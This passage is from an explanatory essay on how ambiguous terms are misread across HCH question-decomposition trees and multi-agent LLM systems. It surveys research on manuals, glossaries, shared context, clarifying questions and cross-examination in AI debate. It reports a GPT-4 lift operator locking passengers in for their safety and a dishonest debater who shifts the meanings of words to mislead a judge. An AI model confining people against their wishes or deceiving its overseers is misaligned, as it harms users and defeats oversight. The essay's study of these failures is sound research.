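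The same thing happens when one model divides work among others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a tool in which a lead model splits a research question among other models, called subagents, that search in parallel. At first the lead model gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

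The instruction didn't specify which shortage to cover or how to divide the work. The lead model couldn't steer the subagents while they worked, and the subagents couldn't coordinate with each other, so a mistake would go uncorrected at least until they reported back. Anthropic responded by teaching the lead model to write fuller task descriptions.

Despite such problems, the tool performed 90.2 per cent better than a single model on Anthropic's internal test. It did especially well on questions that divide into independent parts, such as finding all the board members of a long list of companies, where a misread instruction spoils only one part. Anthropic considered the approach a poor fit for work in which every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on each other. Such work suffers most when agents read the same term differently.

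*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 records of groups of models working together into 14 types. Agents acted on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification in 6.8 per cent of the failures, drifted away from the task in 7.4 per cent, and withheld useful information in only 0.85 per cent. The last type is closest to giving an answer without saying how the question was read, though it may also be the hardest to spot in a record, since a bare number looks complete.

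These percentages may not carry over to an HCH tree. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and newer ones may ask for clarification more readily. The systems also had a shared workspace, which a tree lacks. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the list of failures with those among agents who keep their information private and work for different people. Among these agents, some types of failure disappear, such as losing the history of a shared conversation, but others become more severe, including some failures to check a result. Copies in a tree all work for the same person, so they only partly resemble these agents.

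He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, used the records that Cemri and colleagues had collected to estimate how often a single handover goes wrong. If each handover independently goes off-target with probability q, and a given system has a baseline failure rate of α for other reasons, then the chance of at least one such failure in a run with h handovers is

1 − (1 − α)(1 − q)ʰ

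Fitting this to 1,012 of the records gave a q of about 0.061, meaning that about one handover in sixteen goes off-target. The four-level tree described earlier has 121 nodes and so 120 handovers, about seven of which would be expected to go off-target. All 120 would go as intended in about one of every 1,900 attempts. A question at the bottom of the tree has passed through four handovers, and all four would go as intended about 78 per cent of the time.

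One in sixteen is probably too high a rate for misreadings. It includes every kind of breakdown between agents, and counting only derailed tasks and ignored messages lowers it to about one in 43. Runs that go wrong also tend to involve more handovers, which inflates the estimate, and most of the evidence that failures increase with the number of handovers comes from one system. But even at one in 43, there is only about a 6 per cent chance that all 120 handovers would succeed.

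Letting the agents see each other's work doesn't necessarily correct a wrong reading. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. In each debate, several models answered the same question, read each other's answers and tried again. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at about 35 per cent, but the agents kept to a wrong framing of the problem in 60 per cent of the failed debates and only 8 per cent of the successful ones.

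This is indirect evidence about trees, because wrong framings include more than misread terms and agents in a debate all work on the whole question. It is most relevant to trees that use one model at every node. Teams using a single model had fewer communication problems than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from mistakes, which Pitre and colleagues attribute to shared blind spots. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. On two sets of questions that required linking several facts, letting the agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent and made wrong framings less common.

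## Writing instructions for the people who answer

If two copies might take "largest" in different senses, the obvious remedy is to tell them beforehand which sense to use. William Saunders proposed something similar, though he was thinking more about safety than about ambiguity. He thought his Mechanical Turk picture of HCH left out the design work that might keep a large tree safe. In another version, a team of AI safety researchers led by Alice writes an "Overseer's Manual", with rules for splitting and answering questions corrigibly, so that users stay informed and able to correct the system. Bob studies the manual and applies its rules, and the team checks his work. Alice's team has already run many experiments with people like Bob, so it knows what kinds of subquestions and answers to expect from him.

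Saunders wrote that Bob is, in effect, a compressed lookup table. A full table, listing every permitted question with the subquestions to ask and a way to combine the answers, would be too long to write down. Saunders compared this to translating ten-word English sentences into German. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word strings. Even if only one in 10²⁰ is a sensible sentence, a list of translations would need 10²⁰ entries. But a person can learn to translate any of these sentences as it comes up, and Bob can do much the same with questions once he has learned the manual.

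A commenter objected that if Bob only unpacks a table, Alice's team has to foresee every serious mistake in reasoning, and part of HCH's appeal was that nobody would have to. Saunders partly agreed but pointed out that Bob can notice a typo in a question and still answer it correctly, where a table would fail. When a question is ambiguous, the same common sense can also lead him to settle on "most beds" without noticing that he has made a choice. A good manual would let him repair a question when there is only one sensible way to do it, and teach him to look for a second reading and report any he finds.

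### What the manual has to settle

Saunders gave no sample rules, but the ways in which trees go wrong suggest what they would need to cover.

| What Bob has to decide | What the manual might tell him |
|---|---|
| Whether to answer or split | Answer if you can find a source within five minutes. Otherwise split. |
| How to word a subquestion | Write for a stranger. Give full names, dates and units, and say what the answer is for. |
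| Which reading to assume | Choose the one that fits the stated purpose, and name it in your reply. |
| What form the answer takes | Give the figure first, then its unit, date and source. |
| When to give up | Reply "cannot answer" and say what is missing. Don't fill the gap with a guess. |

The rule about wording probably matters most, because only the parent knows what the answer is for. For example, a parent might write, "How many people work at Riverside? I'm going to divide by the number of jobs in the city." The second sentence takes a few seconds to add, and from it the child can tell that the parent wants a headcount.

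Parents will sometimes forget to do this, so the child needs a rule too. It might say:

> If your question has two or three readings with different answers, answer each one and say which reading each answer is for. If it has more than three, list the readings instead of answering.

Suppose a copy working on the cost of laser eye surgery wants to include lost pay, and asks a child, "How long does recovery take?" The child finds that patients usually return to work after two days, but their eyesight can take three months to settle. Without the rule, the child might well reply, "Three months." That is about 65 working days, so at 200 dollars a day the parent would add 13,000 dollars to the price of a 3,000-dollar operation. With the rule, the child replies, "Two days until most people go back to work, and up to three months until their eyesight settles." The parent sees that the first figure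 is the relevant one and adds 400 dollars.

The rule helps only if the child notices both readings. Alice could add prompts for common cases, such as "from when until when?" for any length of time. The rule is also vague about whether 7,400 and 7,380 count as different answers. Alice could tell Bob to ignore differences of less than one per cent, but then she would need an exception for close elections.

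### Testing the manual on people

Alice can't find all these gaps by rereading her own rules, because she knows what she meant. Researchers who use crowd workers have the same problem with the instructions they write, and their methods for dealing with it can be combined into a procedure.

1. Check the text for standard omissions.
2. Ask people to look for cases that the rules don't settle.
3. Have people answer a sample of questions, and compare their answers.
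4. Rule on each unclear case and add the ruling to the manual.
5. Test new workers before they start.

Software can do part of the checking. *TaskLint* (Manam, Thomas and Quinn, 2022) lists 25 kinds of ambiguity in crowd tasks and describes a program that looks for 19 of them. The program might flag a request for a building's height that doesn't specify units, a date like 3/5/1980 that could be in March or May, or an unclear reference to Columbus. It can't detect incorrect steps in the instructions or questions that will turn out to have two answers.

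To test the program, the researchers had 20 novices write instructions for three web searches each. They showed the novices the finished answers and asked for instructions that would lead a stranger to them, because describing the information to ask for would have suggested wording to them. The novices then revised their instructions after reading the program's warnings. When 439 workers followed either the original or the revised instructions, the odds of a correct answer were 1.58 times as high with the revised ones. That would raise a success rate of 50 per cent to about 61 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from rereading the instructions, since nobody revised them without the warnings.

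The novices found 154 of the 330 warnings useful. The most common warning, made 76 times, was that the instructions didn't tell workers what to do if there was no answer. Alice could also use the same experimental design to test how well people word subquestions. She would give each person a target answer, have them write a question for it, and see whether strangers give that answer.

People notice other gaps only when they think of an awkward case. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) had workers look for such cases with the question "Is there a dog in this image?" Fifteen workers each searched the internet for an image that made the question ambiguous, and gave it a short label. Another fifteen did the same but could see what earlier workers had found. Nine workers in the first group and 14 in the second found a plausible example. The first group found four distinct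 kinds of ambiguity, and the second found six.

In an earlier pilot, one worker submitted a Chihuahua with the label "toy dog". The researchers had assumed that toy dogs were children's toys, and learned from this that the term also refers to small breeds. Another worker sent a picture of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

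More gaps appear when people do the actual work. *Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) describes a procedure for finding them. Workers answer a sample of questions using the draft instructions, and software picks out the questions on which they disagree. Other workers then judge whether each of these could have more than one correct answer. If they think it could, they suggest a rule that would settle it; otherwise they give the answer and their reasons, which can later serve as a test question. Three opinions on each of 300 pictures, at five cents per opinion, cost $45 before fees.

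Sometimes workers were each sure that a question had only one right answer, but gave different answers. Bragg and colleagues count such questions as ambiguous too. Alice should do the same, so she needs to compare Bob's answers with other people's as well as ask him whether anything was unclear.

The evidence that Sprout produces better instructions is weak. Eleven people, nearly all of them graduate students, used it on one task and sorted examples without it on another, with 18 minutes for each. Two experts scored the instructions from one to five by how many kinds of unclear case they covered. On the task about pictures of cars, instructions written with Sprout averaged 4.0 from one expert and 3.2 from the other, compared with 2.8 and 2.0 for those written without it. Chance alone would produce gaps that large about one time in nine. On the task about travel websites, there was no difference.

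### Who settles the unclear cases

Alice would save time if workers could also make the rulings. *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) tried this with 34 web-search tasks containing 65 planted ambiguities. One task asked when the Harry Potter movie came out, without saying which film or which country. Workers could either ask a question or edit the instructions, and either way they had to guess what the requester wanted. They earned a bonus of ten cents for a right guess and five cents for a wrong one. For some workers, the requester confirmed or corrected the guess within three minutes. Others carried on without waiting, and their guess became part of the instructions for all later workers unless the requester overruled it.

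| | Correct answers after asking | Correct answers after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Requester replied within three minutes | 63% | 64% |
| Workers carried on without a reply | 41% | 40% |

Workers who had no way to clarify the instructions were right 39 per cent of the time. Unchecked guesses about the meaning barely helped, because the right ones helped later workers about as much as the wrong ones misled them. Workers were quite good at noticing ambiguities but bad at choosing among the possible meanings. A requester's reply helped a lot, but Manam and Quinn played the requester and had planted the ambiguities themselves, so they always knew what to say.

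A crowd can also agree on the wrong meaning. In two of their tasks, Pradhan and colleagues wanted workers to use a counterintuitive meaning, such as counting wolves and foxes as dogs. Nine workers labelled each image with only random examples to guide them, and the majority was wrong about more than half of the ambiguous images. Comparing answers wouldn't reveal this kind of mistake, so Alice has to check some of the answers on which everyone agrees against what she wanted.

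The form of her rulings also matters. In the same experiments, examples of unclear cases helped workers more than random examples did. Short labels such as "robot dog" worked better than pictures or labels with pictures, perhaps because a single picture can be a poor example of its kind. Workers also extended rulings to similar cases. When they learned that robot dogs didn't count, they got better at rejecting stuffed toys too. A manual may therefore need fewer rules if each names a kind of case.

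Bragg and colleagues turn the collected test questions into a short tutorial and an exam, which workers must pass before starting the task. They cite a large controlled study which found that training and screening workers improved quality more than other measures did. Requesters with less time could at least post a few sample tasks first and ask workers for comments. *Prototype Tasks* reports a field experiment in which tasks revised this way produced better work than the originals.

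All these methods suit the manual better than they suit individual subquestions. A requester uses the same instructions for hundreds of pictures, which makes testing worthwhile, but a copy in a tree usually asks a subquestion only once. Nobody can test the subquestion's wording in advance, so Alice has to test the rules people follow when they write subquestions.

### Rules that many copies of a model must read alike

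A model in Bob's place would have the manual in front of it on every call but would still have to interpret it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows some of the methods courts use to settle disputes about what a written rule means. In one of its examples, GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which say that a robot must not let a human come to harm through inaction. A previous passenger has mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple now wants to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locks them in the lift for their own safety, and later lets them out because keeping them there might do more harm than good.

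To measure how common such problems are, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic had published for its Claude models, a list of principles for how they should behave. Five open models then judged whether replies from real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85 per cent. These were mid-sized models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may agree more often.

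The study measures disagreement among the judges by the entropy of their verdicts. This is the sum of −p log₂ p over all verdicts, where p is the share of judges giving each one. With two possible verdicts, the entropy is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split gives 0.72, and an eleven-to-one split gives 0.41.

Telling the models how to read a rule reduced disagreement. The researchers wrote 12 such instructions based on principles that courts use, such as keeping to the literal wording or following the rule's purpose. They tested these on the five most disputed rules, and on each one the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when given no instruction. Almost any of the 12 reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few helped on others. A manual could easily include such an instruction, though Alice would have to test which one works for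 her rules.

The researchers also tried rewording the rules, using a small model to suggest revisions. They looked for versions on which a single judge model reached the same verdict whichever of the 12 instructions it followed. The table shows shortened versions of three of the five revised rules, with the average entropy over 5,000 new conversations.

| Original: a response must … | Revised: a response must … | Entropy before | Entropy after |
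|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

Small changes in wording removed most of the disagreement. The original rule on torture is hard to apply to a cake recipe, which neither opposes nor supports torture, while the revised rule is easy to apply. But the revised rule also requires less. If a user praises torture and the model changes the subject, its reply arguably passes the new rule and fails the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, which suggests that such losses are easy to miss. Low entropy also doesn't show that a rule is good, since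 a rule that every response broke would have zero entropy. As He and colleagues acknowledge, more consistent verdicts are not necessarily the ones the rule's author wanted.

Longer rules can also make models agree more often. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) compared one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with detailed documents (the one on harassment is more than 300 lines long). With the short definitions, two models disagreed about between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations. With the long ones, the stronger models disagreed about fewer than 3 in 1,000, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, but they tested the documents on conversations they hadn't used to write them.

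They also gave the long documents to people. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 the three readers did not all give the same label when judging whether someone was trying to cause harm.

| | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Berlin and Swanda think that people can't hold so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition. They looked at cases where most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found that the people had often flagged alarming language without following the document's steps, or had filed a conversation under a neighbouring category. Some models also struggled with long rules. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT-5.4 model they tested, disagreed about ten times as often as the larger ones.

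### What agreement can hide

Berlin and Swanda use disagreement between models to improve their documents. When two models label a conversation differently, software finds the passage in the document that caused the disagreement and drafts a change. A person accepts, alters or rejects the change, and the models then relabel the same test conversations to check that it worked and broke nothing else. The method only works with models from different companies, because models from the same family share biases and may agree about an unclear rule. Someone who plans to use one model at every node of a tree should therefore test the manual on several models.

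The tests with altered programming exercises showed that a model's attempts vary more when instructions are unclear, and *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that different models also differ more from each other. But a model can also be consistent for superficial reasons. One programming exercise in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) left unclear how to treat an empty word. When the model restated the exercise in two formal languages, its attempts within each language mostly agreed. Only comparing the languages revealed a second plausible reading. Alice could similarly put the same test question to the model in several formats.

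More detailed instructions can produce agreement on the wrong answer. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a panel of models judged which requirements in a set of rules an automatic checker could verify. Fuller instructions reduced the share of contested requirements by 30.9 percentage points for the EU's AI Act and by 19.6 points for rules from FINRA, the American stockbroker regulator. They didn't reduce it for rules for AI agents. *Not Self-Decidable* concludes that the instructions suppressed disagreement more than they resolved it, and moved the models away from the right answer. It also reports a like-for-like comparison in which accuracy improved, so the study is a better argument for caution about agreement than for short instructions.

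Neither agreement nor disagreement between models reliably shows whether a rule is faulty. Models may disagree because of how developers trained them, and they may all resolve a contradiction in the same way, so that nobody notices it. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* about OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. They therefore had a model examine the text itself. They split the document into 405 rules, grouped those on related topics, and had the model look for pairs that conflict. For each conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which no response could satisfy both rules, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

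The model reported 13 conflicts. The researchers confirmed five, at a cost of about $11 each, and the other eight were false alarms. One rule says that when users ask for a change to a text, the model should leave everything else alone. Another says that code should run. If someone asks the model to add comments to a program with a syntax error and return only the code, it has to break one of these rules. Both rules are sensible, and their authors would probably not have noticed the problem by reading either one alone. The check may have missed other conflicts, but a person could review all 13 reports in an afternoon.

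### Rules that keep growing

Each ruling makes the manual longer, and each new rule can conflict with any of the others. With 405 rules there are 81,810 pairs, and doubling the number of rules would roughly quadruple that. The Model Spec reduces the problem by giving its sections different levels of authority, so that a higher-level rule overrides a lower-level one. A manual could do the same by putting, for example, "state your reading" above "keep replies short". That wouldn't help with conflicts between rules at the same level, and all five conflicts that Xie and colleagues found were of this kind.

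Long instructions also burden people more than models. At 250 words a minute, Bob would need 20 minutes to read a 5,000-word manual, but he has only 15 minutes per question. He would have to learn it beforehand, and again whenever Alice changed it. A model can read the whole manual on every call, though in a tree of 121 nodes that adds 605,000 words of reading.

A manual for people therefore has to leave out most rare cases. Alice should probably have Bob report them, so that she can write rules only for the ones that keep coming up. She can include more rare cases in a manual for models, if she reruns the old tests after every change and checks some of the answers herself.

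## Giving every copy the same reference material, and letting it ask back

Bob can learn from a manual to name the reading he chose, but Hugh has to explain what he means by "largest" in this particular question. He can write it where the copies will see it or answer when they ask. He could share anything from a two-line glossary to the whole tree. Sharing more prevents more misreadings, but the copies need more time to read it.

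### A glossary written at the root

Before Hugh splits his question, he can define its terms, and the system can show the definitions to every copy. For the hospital question he might write:

> Largest hospital: the one inside the city limits with the most employees.
> Employees: everyone on the payroll, counting each part-timer as one person.

The child who would have picked Northgate for its beds now picks Riverside. The copies who look up Riverside's staff and the city's jobs both know to count people, so the percentage should no longer mix two units.

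Two of the four failures remain. A copy may still reply "5,900" without the unit if the first staffing report they find gives 5,900 full-time equivalents. This is now more likely to mislead Hugh, because the glossary gives him a reason to assume that every figure is a headcount. The glossary also can't change what "We employ 9,500 people" meant in Riverside's annual report, since whoever wrote the report never saw the glossary. And the definitions leave new cases open, such as agency nurses who work at Riverside but are on another company's payroll.

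If Hugh writes "metropolitan area" instead of "city limits" by mistake, every copy works on Lakeside and he gets 8.8 per cent. If he makes such a mistake one time in twenty, five subtasks that use the entry will all have the right meaning 95 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for five equally reliable copies who guess independently. The glossary is clearly more reliable, but its errors can be harder to notice, because copies who share a wrong entry agree with each other, while copies who guess separately may give conflicting answers that reveal a problem.

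Hugh should therefore test the glossary before the tree starts, as Alice tests her manual. He could, for example, have a few people apply it to cases where he knows the answer.

### A summary handed down the tree

Hugh can define only the terms he foresees. His question about laser surgery doesn't mention recovery, which comes up when a copy further down the tree works out lost pay. Parents can pass their children a summary and add to it as the tree grows. The summary includes the root question, the purpose of the child's subquestion, and the interpretations that the copies above have chosen. A child asked how long recovery takes would then know that the answer is needed to calculate lost pay, and would give the two days until patients return to work.

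If each parent rewrites the summary to keep it short, details get lost. A detail that each parent keeps 95 per cent of the time survives four handovers 81 per cent of the time. Parents can avoid this by copying definitions word for word, but this makes the summary longer. A mistake in a summary spreads less far than one in a glossary, because it reaches only the copies below it. In the four-level tree of 121 nodes, a mistake in the summary that the root writes for one child affects 40 nodes, and the same mistake one level down affects 13.

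Summaries can also give workers a sense of a text that is too long for any one of them to read. In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) asked crowd workers to rate the importance of scenes in a story and a film, which normally requires knowing the whole plot. Workers first summarised neighbouring parts together, then repeatedly combined those summaries into a tree covering the whole work. Workers then used the summaries to judge single scenes, and Verroios and Bernstein weighted the ratings so that minor branches of the tree didn't count for too much.

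The ratings were nearly as accurate as those of workers who had seen the entire story or film, and much more accurate than those of workers who had each seen a separate segment. The film lasted 100 minutes and the 4,000-word story takes about 16 minutes to read, so a copy, which has 15 minutes, could not finish either. Crowd workers also used the method to solve a puzzle with 462,000 interlocking pieces.

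A summary of this kind might have helped the judges in Ought's film trial who took "rich kids" to mean teenagers, but only if it mentioned that one of the characters had graduated from college. Someone summarising a review would probably leave that out. Summaries keep the broad plot, which determines how important a scene is, but drop small details that can determine what a word means.

### A document that everyone can read

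A shared document lets one branch of the tree learn what another has decided, which a glossary or a summary does not. If the copy who counts Riverside's staff leaves out agency nurses, the copy who counts the city's jobs should do the same. The first copy can write this ruling in the document, and the second can follow it. This works only if the second copy reads the document after the first has written in it, and two copies who work at the same time may write contradictory rulings. A wrong ruling reaches everyone who reads it later, in any branch. The system also has to store the version each copy saw, or the record won't show what that copy based their answer on.

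Programmers already use something similar with coding agents. More than 60,000 public software projects contain a file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the project and its conventions to any agent working on it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help, using four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones. The agents worked on the tasks without a file and with a file written by a model. On the 138 tasks, they also worked with the developers' own file.

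The files made little difference to success. Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 per cent on the first set and 2 per cent on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 per cent. Any of these differences could easily be due to chance. But the model-written files raised the cost of a task by 20 to 23 per cent, and the developers' files by up to 19 per cent.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used a Python tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They would presumably follow a wrong instruction just as often. Overviews of the project were less useful, since agents with a file took about as long to find the relevant code as agents without one, or longer. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the project. By the same logic,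 Hugh should define "largest" if he means something unusual by it, and leave out the history of the hospital.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared two ways of delivering the reference material. Some agents could see the whole file throughout, while others could choose to open pages on particular topics. The table shows how often their code passed all the tests, over three attempts at each of 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex.

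| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No reference material | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file always in view | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Again there was no clear effect. But with 17 tasks, the study would have detected even a 30-point improvement only 57 per cent of the time, so it can't rule out a useful one. For two of the three projects, the pages contained 10 to 18 times as many words as the file, so the comparison tests the amount of text as well as how it was delivered.

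Khatri looked at the attempts that nearly passed and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than information. In one task, the agent should have renewed a login token in advance, but wrote code that retried after a failure. The clearest benefit was speed. One project's file warned that its full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file always in view, and 1.67 times with the separate page. Its average time per attempt fell from 45 minutes to 34. The speed result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

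Neither study provides much evidence about ambiguity. Many of the problem reports behind the 138 tasks were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite them as detailed descriptions. That removed much of the ambiguity a glossary would clear up. A fairer test for a tree would leave the tasks vague and put the intended meaning in the file.

### Looking at the pages above

The answer to a copy's doubt is often already in the tree, on a page the copy can't see. Ought proposed a command called "reflect", which turns the tree of workspaces into data that a copy can ask others to examine. If the data includes the pages above, a copy who doesn't know which unit the parent needs can ask a new copy instead of the parent. The new copy opens the parent's page, sees that the next subquestion is "How many people work in the city?", and replies that a headcount would be best.

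Inspecting the pages above prevents misreadings that depend on what an answer is for, as long as the parent wrote the purpose down. Ought set the same condition: inspection can replace communication only if what people keep in their heads matters little compared with what is on the page. A mistake on a page above misleads only the copies who consult it. But a copy who doesn't notice that "largest" is ambiguous has no reason to look, whereas a glossary given to every copy would have included the intended meaning anyway.

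Ought also wanted the command for a broader purpose. Each copy may do something that seems sensible on their own page while the tree as a whole goes wrong, and nobody can see it. Copies who could examine the tree might find such failures, but they would have to examine it one page at a time, which is as hard as any other large problem. Ought worried that a tree might not become good enough to examine itself unless it could already do so.

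### How much context to pass on

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued in June 2025 for sharing nearly everything. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives two principles, which are to share context and to remember that actions carry implicit decisions. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the first principle more fully, as a rule to share agents' full traces (the record of all their work), not only their messages.

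*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone. In its example, agents build a clone of the game Flappy Bird. If one draws the background and another draws the bird, each has to choose a style, and the results may not match even if both follow their instructions. Similarly, the copy in the hospital tree who replies "Northgate" has decided that size means beds. That decision isn't visible in the reply, but it probably would be in the full trace.

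The table estimates the reading time each level of sharing would require in the tree of 121 nodes. It assumes that people read 250 words a minute and work one after another. The glossary and each page are 200 words long, each summary is 100 words, and each copy adds 20 words to the shared document.

| What a copy reads | Most that one copy reads | Reading in the whole tree | Whom a mistake can reach |
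|---|---|---|---|
| Summary from the parent | 100 words | 0.8 hours | Everyone below |
| Glossary | 200 words | 1.6 hours | Everyone |
| All pages above | 800 words | 5.7 hours | Everyone below |
| Shared document | 2,400 words | 9.7 hours | Everyone who works later |
| All earlier pages | 24,000 words | 97 hours | Everyone who works later |

The tree's work itself takes 30.25 hours, so reading every earlier page would more than quadruple the total. The last copy would need 96 minutes to read it all but has only 15. Models read much faster, but full traces can also mislead them. Drew Breunig calls it "context poisoning" when an error gets into a model's context and the model keeps referring back to it (cited in Willison, 2025). The small models trained on arithmetic also did better with less text in their context.

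Anthropic's research tool, by contrast, did well with separate subagents. The two companies had different work in mind. According to Plushcap's summary of a post by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, separate agents are easier to manage when they mostly read than when they mostly write. Cognition has since built systems with several agents itself, and Yan describes what it learned in *Multi-Agents*. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), the new rule is that extra agents can research or review, but only one can write.

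A tree that answers questions is in between. Most copies only look things up, but a parent who divides one child's number by another's needs both children to have made the same choices. Sharing those choices should give most of the benefit of sharing full traces. A copy could end their reply with a line such as "counted heads, left out agency staff", for the parent to compare with the other child's. This adds only a few words to each reply, but it misses any choice that a copy made without noticing.

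### Asking the person who asked

A child who does notice an ambiguity can ask the parent which reading they meant, which can prevent hours of work on the wrong hospital. If the tree allows follow-up messages, a parent can also ask a child how they arrived at a figure, but this can only uncover the mistake after the work is done.

Whether a copy should ask depends on how much work a wrong guess would waste. Suppose a child would guess the wrong reading 20 per cent of the time, and asking takes two minutes of the child's time and two of the parent's. For a copy at the bottom of the tree, a wrong guess wastes 15 minutes, so guessing wastes three minutes on average, slightly less than the four minutes it takes to ask. A child of the root directs 40 nodes' worth of work, or ten hours, so guessing wastes two hours on average. These figures assume that someone discovers the mistake and has the work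 redone. An undiscovered mistake can spoil the final answer, so copies should ask more readily than the figures suggest.

The alternative to asking back is to answer every reading of the question. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked three people which of the two they would prefer for each of 100 ambiguous questions. All three preferred a clarifying question in 23 cases and the full set of answers in five. Those five questions had at most three readings each, which fits the manual's rule about answering each reading only when there are few. But these people were imagining themselves as users who could reply at once, and a parent who has moved on to something else may prefer all the answers.

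Writing a good clarifying question is harder than it seems. Lee and colleagues collected 5,653 ambiguous questions and had a model, InstructGPT, draft a clarifying question for each. Editors revised 72 per cent of the drafts. For a question about when the £20 note came out, the model offered a choice between series F and series E, and an editor added a variant of series E. Without that option, someone who meant the variant would have had to pick a wrong answer, and the system would have treated that answer as what they meant.

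Lee and colleagues also tested systems on the three steps involved. They report F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision and recall. The systems scored 61.3 at recognising ambiguous questions, 25.1 at writing clarifying questions and 40.5 at answering the original question once they knew which reading to use. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so these scores are probably out of date, but the second and third steps still depend on recognising that the question is ambiguous.

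The reply also has to come from someone who knows what the original question meant, as the requester did in Manam and Quinn's crowd experiment. In Ought's design, a different worker may have taken over the parent's workspace by the time a clarifying question arrives. If the page doesn't settle it, the clarifying question has to go further up, possibly all the way to Hugh.

### Questioning an earlier copy

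Asking back assumes that the person who used a term will explain it honestly. Researchers who study debate between AI systems can't assume this. In a debate, two copies of a model defend different answers, and a person who knows less about the subject judges them. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, related debate to HCH in an interview with Daniel Filan by describing each debater as having something like a tree of supporting claims in mind. The debate follows a single path down this tree to a claim the judge can check.

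Barnes and her colleagues tried this with people debating physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could exploit ambiguous words. In a problem about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one part of the argument, and only the ice in another. A judge who saw one part at a time couldn't tell that the meaning had changed.

In a simpler case of the trick, a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The opponent can challenge only one step. If they challenge either count, the debater defends it by including 5 in that range.

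Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe a remedy called cross-examination.

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater.
2. Before choosing what to challenge, the opponent asks the saved copy what a term means. Here they ask which ends of the range "between" includes.
3. The saved copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that suits that part.
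4. If the copy gives a clear answer, the opponent challenges the step that this meaning makes false. If several saved copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

Whatever the saved copy answers, at least one step fails.

| "Between" includes | Three between 0 and 5? | Two between 5 and 10? | Do the two counts add up to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | Yes: 2, 3, 5 | Yes: 5, 7 | No, 5 counts twice |
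| The upper end only | Yes: 2, 3, 5 | No: 7 | Yes |
| The lower end only | No: 2, 3 | Yes: 5, 7 | Yes |
| Neither end | No: 2, 3 | No: 7 | No, 5 is missing |

In effect, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant just after making it. Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but no one could list them all. Saved copies serve much the same purpose because the opponent asks only about the terms that turn out to matter.

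In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. With perfect play, ordinary debate can settle problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Debate with cross-examination can also settle problems in NEXP, including some whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. But both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

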